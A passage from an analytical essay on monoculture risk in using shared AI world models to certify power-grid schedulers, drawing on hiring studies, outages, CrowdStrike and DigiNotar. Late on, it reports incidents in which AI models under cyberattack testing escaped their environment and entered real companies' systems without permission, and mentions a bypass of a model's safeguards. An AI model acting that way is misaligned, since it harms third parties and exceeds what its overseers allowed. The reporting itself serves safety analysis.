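Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore use it and average 6.19, although they would have averaged 6.21 if both had relied on their own staff.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. With the algorithm, the first hire is worth 7.39 on average instead of 7.14, but the second is worth 5.00 instead of 5.27. If the algorithm ranks the wrong person first, the second firm has to choose from the same mistaken list, whereas an independent ranking would give it a separate assessment of the remaining candidates.

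Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, a firm that hires second must do better with an independent ranking than with its competitor's ranking, if the two are equally accurate. Second, it must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, since better candidates are then left over. The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. If one firm uses it, the other prefers its own staff. The algorithm's accuracy is then raised until the other firm is indifferent. At that point, the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm is

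W_AA = U_H + U_AH < U_H + U_HH = W_HH.

U_H is the expected value of the first hire if staff choose it. U_AH is the value of a second hire chosen by staff when the first firm used the algorithm, and U_HH is the value when the first firm used its own staff. The equality expresses the indifference, and the inequality is the second condition. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but the total is still below W_HH.

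In the example, the effect occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A more accurate algorithm benefits both firms. The effect can also be small. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's case with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, and in another case the loss is about 4%. Under one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a particular pattern of errors, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore show that monoculture can do harm in ordinary conditions, but not that it usually does.

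Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof by Robert Kleinberg and colleagues that also limits the loss. If firms choose freely among ranking methods, they achieve at least half the best possible total. But this bound only makes sense if the totals are positive, and Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that totals in their model may not be, because a worker can cost more than they produce. A falsely cleared scheduler can cause losses far larger than any savings it could bring, so the bound gives little reassurance about certification.

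The mechanism does not carry over either. The second firm loses because the first has already hired somebody, but a grid that installs a certified scheduler does not take it away from its neighbours. The gap between what is best for each decision-maker and what is best for all of them could still carry over. Suppose the regulators of thirty grids can use either a shared world model that wrongly clears an unsafe scheduler 1% of the time or models of their own that do so 2% of the time, with independent errors. If all thirty schedulers are unsafe and each regulator considers only its own grid, all of them will choose the shared model because it halves their own risk. But if harm equals the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is 9 units with the shared model and about 0.95 with separate ones.

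### Measuring the failures that all systems share

To compare such arrangements, someone has to measure how often systems fail together. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure of what they call outcome homogenization, the tendency of the same people to get a bad result from every decision-maker. For k systems with failure rates f₁ to f_k, it is

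H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k).

The denominator is the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three systems each wrongly reject 10% of 1,000 applicants and their errors are independent, about one applicant should be rejected by all three. If all three wrongly reject the same 20 applicants, H is 20. If the systems are identical, they wrongly reject the same 100 applicants, and H is 100.

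Dividing by the expected rate allows a fair comparison between accurate and inaccurate systems, but it also means that H alone doesn't measure harm, since three very accurate systems can have a very large H and still rarely fail together.

The measure fits certification well if "failure" means clearing an unsafe system and the rates are calculated over unsafe systems only. Suppose three providers check every scheduler, all three must clear it, and each wrongly clears 1 in 1,000 unsafe schedulers. If their errors were independent, one unsafe scheduler in a billion would get through. An H of 1,000 raises that to one in a million, which may still be acceptable. An H of 500,000 raises it to 1 in 2,000, which is only half the risk of using a single provider.

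Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether systems that share components have a higher H. They trained models to answer several different questions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job, had health insurance or was poor. They compared models that all learned from the same sample of people with models that each learned from a separate sample of the same size from the same population. They used German credit records, US census data and a third dataset, with four types of model.

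Sharing the sample usually raised H. Average error rates were almost the same in both versions, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where H stayed close to 1. An audit that compared only groups could therefore have missed people whom every model failed.

For certification, separate data helps most if it covers different conditions. The separate samples came from the same population, and the difference between the shared-sample and separate-sample versions shrank as the samples grew, because large samples from one population look much alike. If three providers each bought their own operating records from the same mild decade, they would probably build much the same model of the grid, and none of the records would show what happens to gas supplies in severe cold.

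The results for shared foundation models (large, general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues expected H to be highest where adaptation changed the original model least. Among models adapted from CLIP, an image model, those made by adding a simple classifier to the unchanged original did have a higher H than those made by retraining the whole network. But models trained from scratch on a set of celebrity photographs had the highest H. The researchers suggest that these models picked up peculiarities of that one dataset, which CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid.

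With RoBERTa, a language model, adding only a classifier again gave the highest H. A method that left 99.92% of the original parameters unchanged gave about the same H as full retraining, so the number of shared parameters does not predict shared failures very well. A regulator could not assume that two world models built on the same foundation model will make the same errors, or that two built from scratch will not.

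### Shared failures in commercial systems

These were laboratory models, but *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial ones. It used an audit that tracked three systems for each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, judging the sentiment of a text and reading emotions from faces. The systems came from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. On each of the eleven datasets, the three systems were all wrong about the same item more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets, with ratios calculated from the published error rates.

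| Dataset | Error rate of the most accurate system | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (spoken commands) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| YELP (sentiment) | 4.3% | 0.23% | 2.1% | 9 |
| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11.0% | 0.30% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

The rate at which all three systems failed was often about half the error rate of the most accurate one, so when the best system was wrong, at least one of the others was right only about half the time. If the same held for three world models that each wrongly clear 1 in 1,000 unsafe schedulers, about 1 in 2,000 would get past all three. It may not hold, because certifying a scheduler has little in common with recognising speech. But the figures are a reason not to multiply error rates just because the models come from different companies.

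A high H can arise without shared data or code, because some items may be harder for every system. Toups and colleagues found that a simple model of difficulty could fit their data if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. With an average error rate of 10%, each of three systems would be wrong on 35% of the hard items and 1.7% of the easy ones. Even if their errors were independent within each group, all three would fail on about 1.1% of items, which gives an H of about 11.

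Some evidence supported this explanation. In one of the emotion datasets, all three systems failed more often on faces about which human annotators disagreed. But they also failed on some faces that almost all the annotators agreed on, so difficulty for humans was only part of the reason. A regulator needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If the providers share data, the regulator can ask one of them to use different data, but if the weather that threatens a grid is hard for anyone to model, a fourth provider may not help much.

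Human reviewers do not necessarily fail more independently than AI models. Toups and colleagues compared two medical AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The dermatologists' results coincided even more than the models' did. But the models' failures overlapped most on the darkest skin, where both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than independence would predict, compared with 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. An average H across all grids could likewise hide a strong overlap in one type of grid or one kind of weather.

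Improvements to one system did little to reduce the errors that all of them shared. Amazon's system became more accurate on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, but the number of shared failures did not change, because it corrected 78 errors that the other two systems also made and introduced 78 new ones on items the others already got wrong. Across all the improvements in the study, errors that both other systems also made were 27% of the errors available to correct but only about 10% of those corrected. If world models improved in the same way, each provider could report steady progress while the hazards that all of them missed remained.

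### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field study so far. It uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people, and the model then recommended or rejected each applicant. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so several models often judged the same results.

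Of those who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If the decisions had been independent, that figure would have been about 3%, by a rough calculation from the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected for all ten. Some repeat rejections were unavoidable, because 42 of the models were used by more than one company and gave the same person the same score each time. But most applicants faced different models, and they too were rejected for every position more often than independent decisions would predict.

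For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every company matched what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the common vendor caused the excess, but the comparison is not quite fair. The economists designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and even employers deciding independently would tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people every model rejected would have done the jobs well.

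To test what would have happened if people had applied more widely, the researchers also ran 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 of the models. Each was recommended by at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection from every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

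Job applicants benefit if at least one model will always accept them, but the same variation could be harmful in certification. If one clearance were enough and a developer could choose from 495 world models that varied as much as these, the developer of nearly any unsafe system might find one that cleared it. The finding also shows that models from a single provider can give different results. A provider could build a separate model for each kind of system, and those models' errors would then overlap only partly, as they did at pymetrics.

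When all positions were pooled, Black applicants were recommended nearly as often as white applicants (52.5% compared with 58.3%), a gap within US regulators' rule-of-thumb limit. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the gap was large enough to prompt scrutiny. A provider's overall rate of false clearances could similarly hide a bad record for one type of system, so a regulator would need to see the rate for each type.

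### The defence from a fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture in hiring can change who is left without a job, but not how many people are. The usual objection to monoculture is that an applicant whom the shared algorithm ranks low will be rejected everywhere. They reply that a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the runner-up, so a rejection by one firm does not mean a rejection by all. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety.

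This is a good argument about jobs, but it depends on their number being fixed, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would find work under polyculture, but only because there would be more jobs. They regard this as unrealistic for hiring, but certification usually works much like this. A regulator can certify every scheduler that meets the limit and none that doesn't, and certifying one doesn't use up a place that another could have had. The argument therefore does not carry over to certification, where the number of systems cleared can depend a great deal on how many models check them.

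The direction of the change depends on the rule for combining the models' results. Suppose three models err independently, and each makes the wrong decision on 5% of safe schedulers and 5% of unsafe ones.

| | One model | Three models, any one may clear | Three models, all must clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scheduler cleared | 5% | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Safe scheduler refused | 5% | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

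Critics of monoculture in hiring worry mainly about the second row, because the rejected applicant suffers the harm. In certification, the first row usually matters more, because a false clearance can cause a blackout for people who had no part in the decision. A false refusal also does harm, particularly if the grid has to keep a worse scheduler in the meantime. Requiring approval from only one of several models best protects an applicant from being shut out, but it is the most dangerous arrangement in this example.

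The same difference limits what certification can take from Peng and Garg's work on matching markets, which Hedden and Raghavan summarise. In that model, many firms score many candidates, and each score is the candidate's true value plus a random error. Under polyculture the errors are independent, and a candidate gets a job if their highest score exceeds a cutoff that all firms share. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best candidates are hired approaches 100%, provided very large errors are rare enough. (If they are common, the outcome approaches a lottery.)

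This works because the hiring cutoff adjusts. With more firms, every candidate has more chances of a lucky score, so the cutoff rises until the number of people hired equals the number of jobs. A safety limit does not rise automatically when more providers enter the market. If a developer needed only one clearance, each additional provider would give an unsafe system another chance of a lucky score, with no rise in the limit to offset it.

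Limited capacity can also break up a monoculture after it has formed. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 hauliers every day for a month. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to the same haulier, the one that all three companies' models most often chose first. It could not carry everything, so it turned customers away and raised its price, and demand spread to others. Mixing models from the three companies had no clearly detectable effect, but showing the agents each haulier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third.

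The simulation used invented hauliers, but it shows a limit on concentration that certification would probably lack. Checking each additional system takes little extra work, so developers would not turn to a second provider to avoid a queue. A regulator that wanted several providers would have to arrange for them.

Hedden and Raghavan apply most of their analysis to settings like hiring, lending and college admissions, and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. They also discuss film festivals, where the number of winners isn't fixed because every festival could give its prize to the same actor. They accept that monoculture would exclude more people in this case, but expect competition to reduce the effect because audiences would lose interest in ceremonies that always repeated earlier results. Such competition probably wouldn't help with certificates. An independent second opinion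 on a scheduler is useful even when it agrees with the first, and a provider that disagreed only to stand out would add nothing useful.

### Pooling the models

Hedden and Raghavan's other main argument carries over better to certification. Polyculture can outperform monoculture because separate decision-makers bring more information, but a single algorithm that combines theirs can use all of that information too. They compared three arrangements in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. In ordinary monoculture, all firms used the same estimate of each candidate, with an error whose standard deviation was 0.5. In polyculture, each firm had its own equally accurate estimate. In the third arrangement, all firms used the average of those estimates.

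The average did best, polyculture was a close second, and ordinary monoculture was somewhat worse than both, whether the firms hired one after another or all at once. Averaging helps because it cancels independent errors. With 25 firms, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25, or 0.1. Under polyculture, the firms have the same 25 estimates between them, but each decision uses only one.

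This suggests that the accuracy of certification depends less on the number of certifiers than on the number of independent models used for each decision. If several certifiers divide the thirty schedulers among themselves, each scheduler is still assessed by only one model. A single authority could instead run three separately built models on every scheduler, though it could still fail as an organisation.

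The simulation also assumes independent errors, which favours both alternatives to ordinary monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan call this assumption implausible. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, and screening algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Averaging does not cancel errors that all the estimates share. Pooling is also expensive, because somebody has to build all the separate models first. A pool that leaves one out to save money is less diverse than the polyculture it would replace.

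### What a certifier learns from the systems it refuses

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it explores too little. They study it with a standard problem in which people repeatedly choose between two options whose average rewards are unknown. Each person picks whichever option has done better so far and sees only that option's reward. If the better option does badly at first by chance, people may stop choosing it, and then they get no further evidence about it that could correct the mistake.

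Under monoculture, everyone sees all the earlier results, while under polyculture people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. An unlucky start in one group doesn't have to mislead the others, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely than polyculture to fail to identify the better option. Polyculture also did better in a simulated job market with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, even though firms often had to try people further down their lists.

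In the same simulation, firms in a pooled monoculture, where all firms started with the combined information, made much better hires than firms in a polyculture and learned about as much. Hedden and Raghavan add that real platforms often try out uncertain options on purpose, and that a few users who have unusual tastes or like risk can produce enough exploration for everyone. They therefore do not consider the objection decisive.

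Wrongful refusal may be more serious in certification, because a refused system never goes into service. A blackout may eventually reveal that a certifier wrongly cleared a scheduler, but a wrongly refused scheduler has no operating record to show that it was safe. A sole certifier could therefore refuse a whole class of good designs for years without its record showing any mistakes. With several providers, one of them might clear such a design, and the design's performance would then be evidence for the others.

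But this kind of learning is dangerous in certification. A regulator that takes a chance on an unusual scheduler risks a blackout, which is worse than the bad hire a firm risks when it takes a chance on an unusual candidate. Suppose a certifier runs ten trials of every new type of scheduler and permanently refuses the type if any trial fails. A good type fails 5% of trials for harmless reasons, and a dangerous type fails 30%. A sole certifier refuses the good type about 40% of the time. If three certifiers run their own independent trials, the chance that all of them refuse it falls to about 6%, but the chance that at least one clears the dangerous type rises from 2.8% to 8.2%.

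The benefit also depends on any one provider's clearance being enough to put a system into service. If all three must clear it, the strictest provider decides, and the good type is refused about 79% of the time. Requiring all three clearances therefore protects best against false clearances but produces the least evidence about false refusals.

A regulator could get some of that evidence more safely by running a sample of refused schedulers alongside the existing one, without giving them control of the grid, and comparing what they would have done. The trial would have to use measurements from the real grid, because in a simulator built on the certifier's own world model, the refused schedulers would fail again for the same reason.

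## How a single provider can fail

Even a world model that predicts everything correctly can fail the grids that depend on it. The service may go down, an update may be faulty, an intruder may tamper with the model or its data, or a government or owner may withdraw access. Someone may also discover a flaw that voids every certificate at once, and the reaction to the discovery can do damage even if the flaw has never caused an accident.

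The effect of these failures depends on how often the grids use the model. Suppose the thirty schedulers hold 90-day certificates, and one is due for renewal every three days. The grids might need the provider only for these renewals, or they might also run a guardrail that sends every hourly schedule to the provider's model for approval.

### An unavailable service

If the grids need only renewals, a day's outage delays at most one certificate, and a grid that renews a week early is unaffected. If they use the hourly guardrail, all thirty lose their check within the hour. Operators would notice immediately because their queries would fail, and each would have to run its scheduler unchecked or switch to a backup controller. A cautious operator would choose the backup, so one outage could move thirty grids to their backups at the same time. A provider available 99.9% of the time would be down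 for nearly nine hours a year.

Interruptions are common in AI services. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that requests to that model failed unusually often for 42 minutes on 17 June. It reported a second such incident a few hours later and a third that afternoon. Each incident affected the company's chat service, its coding tool and the interface that other firms' software uses, because they all relied on the same model.

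The provider could clear schedules a day ahead, so that a short outage causes no disruption, or give each grid its own copy of the model. Local copies protect best against outages, but they create thirty places where an intruder could steal or alter the model, and the provider must correct each copy separately.

### A faulty update

A faulty update can make the world model too strict or too permissive. If the new version misreads the capacity of every power line as zero, it will reject every schedule, and operators will know within the hour. If it reads the capacities as too high, it will approve schedules that it should reject, and operators may not notice until a line fails.

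The best-known faulty update caused an obvious failure. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the file called for 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, and reading the missing value crashed the computer. A checking program that should have caught the mismatch also had an error. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

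CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to repair many of these by hand. Many customers had chosen to run an older version of the software as a precaution, but that setting did not cover this type of file. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages and has given customers more control over when they receive them.

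For the grids, the equivalent fallback is the previous version of the world model, stored where the update cannot reach it. Staged release would help too, but only with faults that show up quickly. Suppose three grids receive each new version a week before the other twenty-seven. A fault that appears immediately on every grid would disrupt three of them instead of thirty. If the fault has only a 10% chance of appearing on any one grid during the week, the trial has a 27% chance of catching it. A trial held in July will miss a fault that matters only in severe cold. The provider could catch more of the faults that a trial misses by running the old and new versions on stored records, including those from February 2021, and having engineers explain every difference in their answers.

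### Tampering

An intruder who wants an unsafe scheduler put into service could alter the model, or plant false records in its training data so that it learns to rate a certain design as safe. The intruder could also leave the model alone and steal the key the provider uses to sign certificates. Nothing stops working in any of these cases, so tampering is the hardest of the five failures to notice.

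DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that browsers use to check whether a website is genuine. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into its servers and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and found that the false Google certificate had been presented to users at about 300,000 internet addresses, most of them in Iran. The attacker could then have read those users' email.

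DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. That certificate was discovered in late August because a user in Iran saw a warning in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it, so the check that worked was outside the provider. Google's engineers later designed public logs of website certificates, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested. A similar log of safety certificates would let a grid operator or regulator spot one that no verifier had produced, but it would not show whether a genuine certificate was based on an altered model. To detect that, someone would have to compare the model in use with a copy stored elsewhere.

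Google had never been DigiNotar's customer. Browsers trusted many certificate authorities, and almost any of them could vouch for almost any website, so an attacker only needed to find one that was badly defended. Having several providers would create the same weakness in AI certification if a scheduler needed clearance from only one of them.

### Withdrawal of access

A government order can also force a provider to suspend a model that is working properly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to deny access to both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic suspended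 both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputes that the bypass was serious and says several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

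Customers had a fallback during those weeks because the order covered only the two new models. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, Fable 5 sessions already in progress ended with an error and software that called the model stopped working, while new sessions moved to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8. On 17 June, five days into the suspension, three incidents affected Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not give a cause in its notices, so the extra demand may not have caused them.

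A grid operator in the same position might fall back on the provider's previous world model, but only if the order did not cover that model and the existing certificates remained valid. An order against the whole company would remove every version. am.ee also reports that a British minister said the pause had affected UK customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. That question would be urgent for a country that certified its grids with a foreign model. The country could require the provider to deposit a working copy with the national regulator, or approve a second provider under another government. A long notice period in the contract would help if the owner decided to close the service, but would give little protection against an order like the one of 12 June.

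### When every certificate becomes void

Suppose an engineer discovers in January that the certified world model lacks the link between cold weather and gas supply. No blackout has happened yet, but all thirty certificates depend on the model, so none is still valid. The obvious response is to switch the schedulers off.

A grid still needs a schedule for the next hour. If the provider certified the backup controller with the same model, that certificate is void too. The staff would then have to schedule the grid by hand, which they may not have done for years. The regulator therefore has to weigh the danger of running a controller without a valid certificate against the danger of switching to manual scheduling.

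In the earlier example, the missing link gave each grid a 1 in 50 chance of a large blackout per winter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is about 1 in 650 per week. Suppose a sudden handover to staff carries a 1 in 200 chance of a blackout on each grid in the first week and very little risk after that. The table compares the two choices over one week, assuming the same cold spell would hit all thirty grids. It shows harm as both the number of blackouts and, as before, the square of that number.

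| | Expected number of blackouts | Expected harm if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all thirty schedulers running | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Switch all off, handovers fail independently | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Switch all off, handovers fail together | 0.15 | 4.5 |

Switching everything off triples the expected number of blackouts in that week. By the second measure, switching off is still much safer if the handovers fail independently, because it replaces a risk that all the grids share with thirty separate ones. But if all the grids hand over to the same untested backup software, or need the same few experts on the same night, the handovers could fail together, and switching off becomes the worst choice by either measure. If a repair takes more than about three weeks, even the expected number of blackouts is higher with the schedulers left on than with the handover.

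The regulator has better choices than these two if it knows what the flaw is. Forecasters can usually see severe cold coming several days ahead, so the regulator could let the schedulers run in mild weather and require extra reserves that do not depend on gas. It could also move three grids a day to manual control, starting with those most exposed to cold, so that neighbours and specialists could help if a handover went badly. Regular drills, in which each grid runs without its scheduler for a day, would make any later handover less risky.

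Such partial measures are harder to justify after tampering, because nobody may know which certificates are sound. Fox-IT found that the intruder had controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's records, so the company could not be sure it had a complete list of false certificates. Browser makers responded by rejecting all of the company's certificates. But the Dutch government used DigiNotar for many of its online services, and an immediate cut-off would have disrupted them. The government took over the company's operations in early September and asked Microsoft to delay releasing the update that blocked the certificates in the Netherlands. Microsoft delayed it by about a week, so Dutch users continued to trust an authority known to be compromised while public bodies obtained replacement certificates elsewhere. DigiNotar went bankrupt the same month.

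Replacement was possible because other authorities could issue ordinary website certificates quickly. Safety certificates would take longer. If a provider has just enough computing power and staff for routine renewals, it needs a full certificate term to verify every system again. The last of the thirty grids would wait about three months, until after the winter, if certificates lasted 90 days, and two years if they lasted two years. Short terms therefore speed up recovery, because the provider has to maintain more capacity.

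Regulators would also need to agree in advance how serious a flaw must be before it voids a certification. The Fable 5 dispute was partly about this. Anthropic complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a newly found way around an AI model's safeguards, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score each such method by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A scale for world models might similarly measure how much a flaw raises the risk, how many certified systems it affects and how soon the conditions that expose it are likely to arise. A provider would have a commercial interest in low scores, so somebody else should assign them.

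### One well-defended system or several

Computer-security researchers have argued about dependence on one supplier since at least 2003, when Daniel Geer, Rebecca Bace and five co-authors published *CyberInsecurity*. *CyberInsecurity* warned that Microsoft's operating system ran on the great majority of the world's personal computers, so one flaw could expose nearly all of them. An attack could also spread by itself, since each infected computer could infect others with the same flaw. The paper blamed this dependence on lock-in, saying Microsoft had tied its programs so closely to its operating system that customers could hardly leave. It suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry, and that Microsoft should have to publish the details other companies needed to make compatible products.

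The argument about spreading applies less well to certification, because one grid's scheduler does not infect another's, but the argument about lock-in applies directly. If developers have spent years describing their schedulers in a format that only one provider's model can read, a second provider is of little use when the first one fails. A common format would make switching possible, even in a country that normally used a single provider.

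Ken Birman and Fred Schneider answered the general argument in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They divide attacks into three kinds and consider what attackers do when defenders block one of them. Configuration attacks exploit badly configured systems. Uniformity helps against these, because experts can work out one safe configuration and apply it everywhere, whereas an organisation with five different systems has to get five configurations right. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. These attacks are what make identical systems dangerous, but Birman and Schneider point out that diversity need not come from several suppliers, since a computer can automatically rearrange each copy of a program in memory so that an attack written for one copy fails on the next. Trust attacks abuse access or authority that the system accepts as legitimate, and diversity does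 little against them. Birman and Schneider conclude that a monoculture combined with automatic diversity is a sensible defence.

Automatic rearrangement would help protect the servers that run a world model. It would not fix a missing link between cold and gas in the model itself, because every copy would have the same gap. A stolen signing key is closer to a trust attack, and more providers would mean more keys to steal.

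The case for one well-defended provider also rests on money and speed. Good security staff are scarce, and a provider that serves every grid can afford more of them than any of three that share the market. It also has to fix a flaw only once. Suppose one provider with the whole security budget has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year, and each of three providers with a third of the budget has a 3% chance. If the three divide the thirty grids equally and are breached independently, the expected number of grids affected rises from 0.3 to 0.9 a year, and the chance of at least one breach rises from 1% to 8.7%. But the chance that all thirty are affected falls from 1% to about 1 in 37,000.

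The choice therefore depends again on whether losing ten grids is tolerable and losing thirty is not. If all three providers had to clear every scheduler, an intruder would need to breach all of them to get an unsafe one through, and the chance of that would also be about 1 in 37,000. But a breach at any one provider could hold up every renewal, so requiring all three protects against tampering but causes more interruptions. A regulator could limit these interruptions by letting existing certificates stand for a few weeks while the breached provider recovers.

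CrowdStrike's update shows the limits of the argument from speed. Sending one file to everyone within minutes is a good way to block a new attack, but it also let the faulty file reach millions of machines before anyone could stop it.

### Separate providers with a common supplier

Several providers may still depend on the same things. They may rent computers from the same cloud company, use chips from the same manufacturer, buy grid records from the same data firm or operate under the same government. Suppose each of three providers is unavailable 0.1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the others. All three would then be unavailable together for about a thirtieth of a second a year. If they also share a cloud service that is down 0.05% of the time, they would be unavailable together for more than four hours a year. Offering one provider's model through several cloud services does not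 solve the problem either. Fable 5 was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and from Anthropic itself, and the suspension removed it from all of them.

Four competing AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, discovered in 2026 that they shared a supplier in this sense. All of them used Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, usually in simulated networks with fictional targets. During such tests, models from all four developers reached real organisations' systems without permission.

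The companies' accounts mostly agree. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of three organisations in incidents involving an outside firm's test environment. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Irregular had meant to isolate its tests from the internet but had set up the environment wrongly, and that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. A Meta spokesperson also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026). Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reported that Google gave a similar explanation in September and said its model had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Google did not consider the incidents a sign of misalignment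 or think they required public disclosure.

In its August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepts that it left internet access on unintentionally and failed to notice that the fictional name it used belonged to someone. It attributes the incidents disclosed by then to one test scenario. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that, after Google's announcement, Irregular said all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. She concludes that the seemingly separate breakouts at different companies were largely one problem at one supplier.

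This is good evidence of a shared cause, because competitors and the supplier agree on it and the supplier has admitted its own mistake. But all of it comes from companies involved in the incidents. The Record points out that Irregular's post added nothing to the earlier disclosures and did not give the number of incidents, and Irregular described its audit as unfinished. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review. The shared cause also explains only how the models got online. Irregular says the models were not instructed to attack the real site and stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, so their own behaviour also contributed.

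Google's incidents happened in May, but Irregular didn't tell the companies about the problem until late July. The incidents were hard to find because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, and logs of simulated attacks look suspicious even when nothing has gone wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes that case from the misconfigurations because an agent found its own way onto the internet through an unknown vulnerability.

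Once Irregular knew about the problem, one repair covered all its customers. It disabled the test and, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), cut off internet access for every model it tests. The public took longer to find out, because the four companies announced separately over seven weeks. A regulator that relied on each provider to report its own failures could therefore take weeks to learn that several reports had the same cause, unless suppliers also had to report directly to the regulator.

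A different tester might not have avoided trouble either. In late July, models from OpenAI and another developer also went beyond their limits in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given them internet access. According to OpenAI, the models had been told which systems were out of scope but not how they could use the internet. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

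## Whether separately built models make different errors

Even providers that share no supplier may build world models that make the same mistakes. Software engineers encountered this problem with N-version programming, a technique from the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used a similar pair to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed.

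Engineers often estimated the reliability of systems that combined several separately built versions by multiplying the versions' failure rates. The guaranteed-safe AI proposal treats redundant components the same way. This method is valid only if people who work separately make unrelated mistakes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

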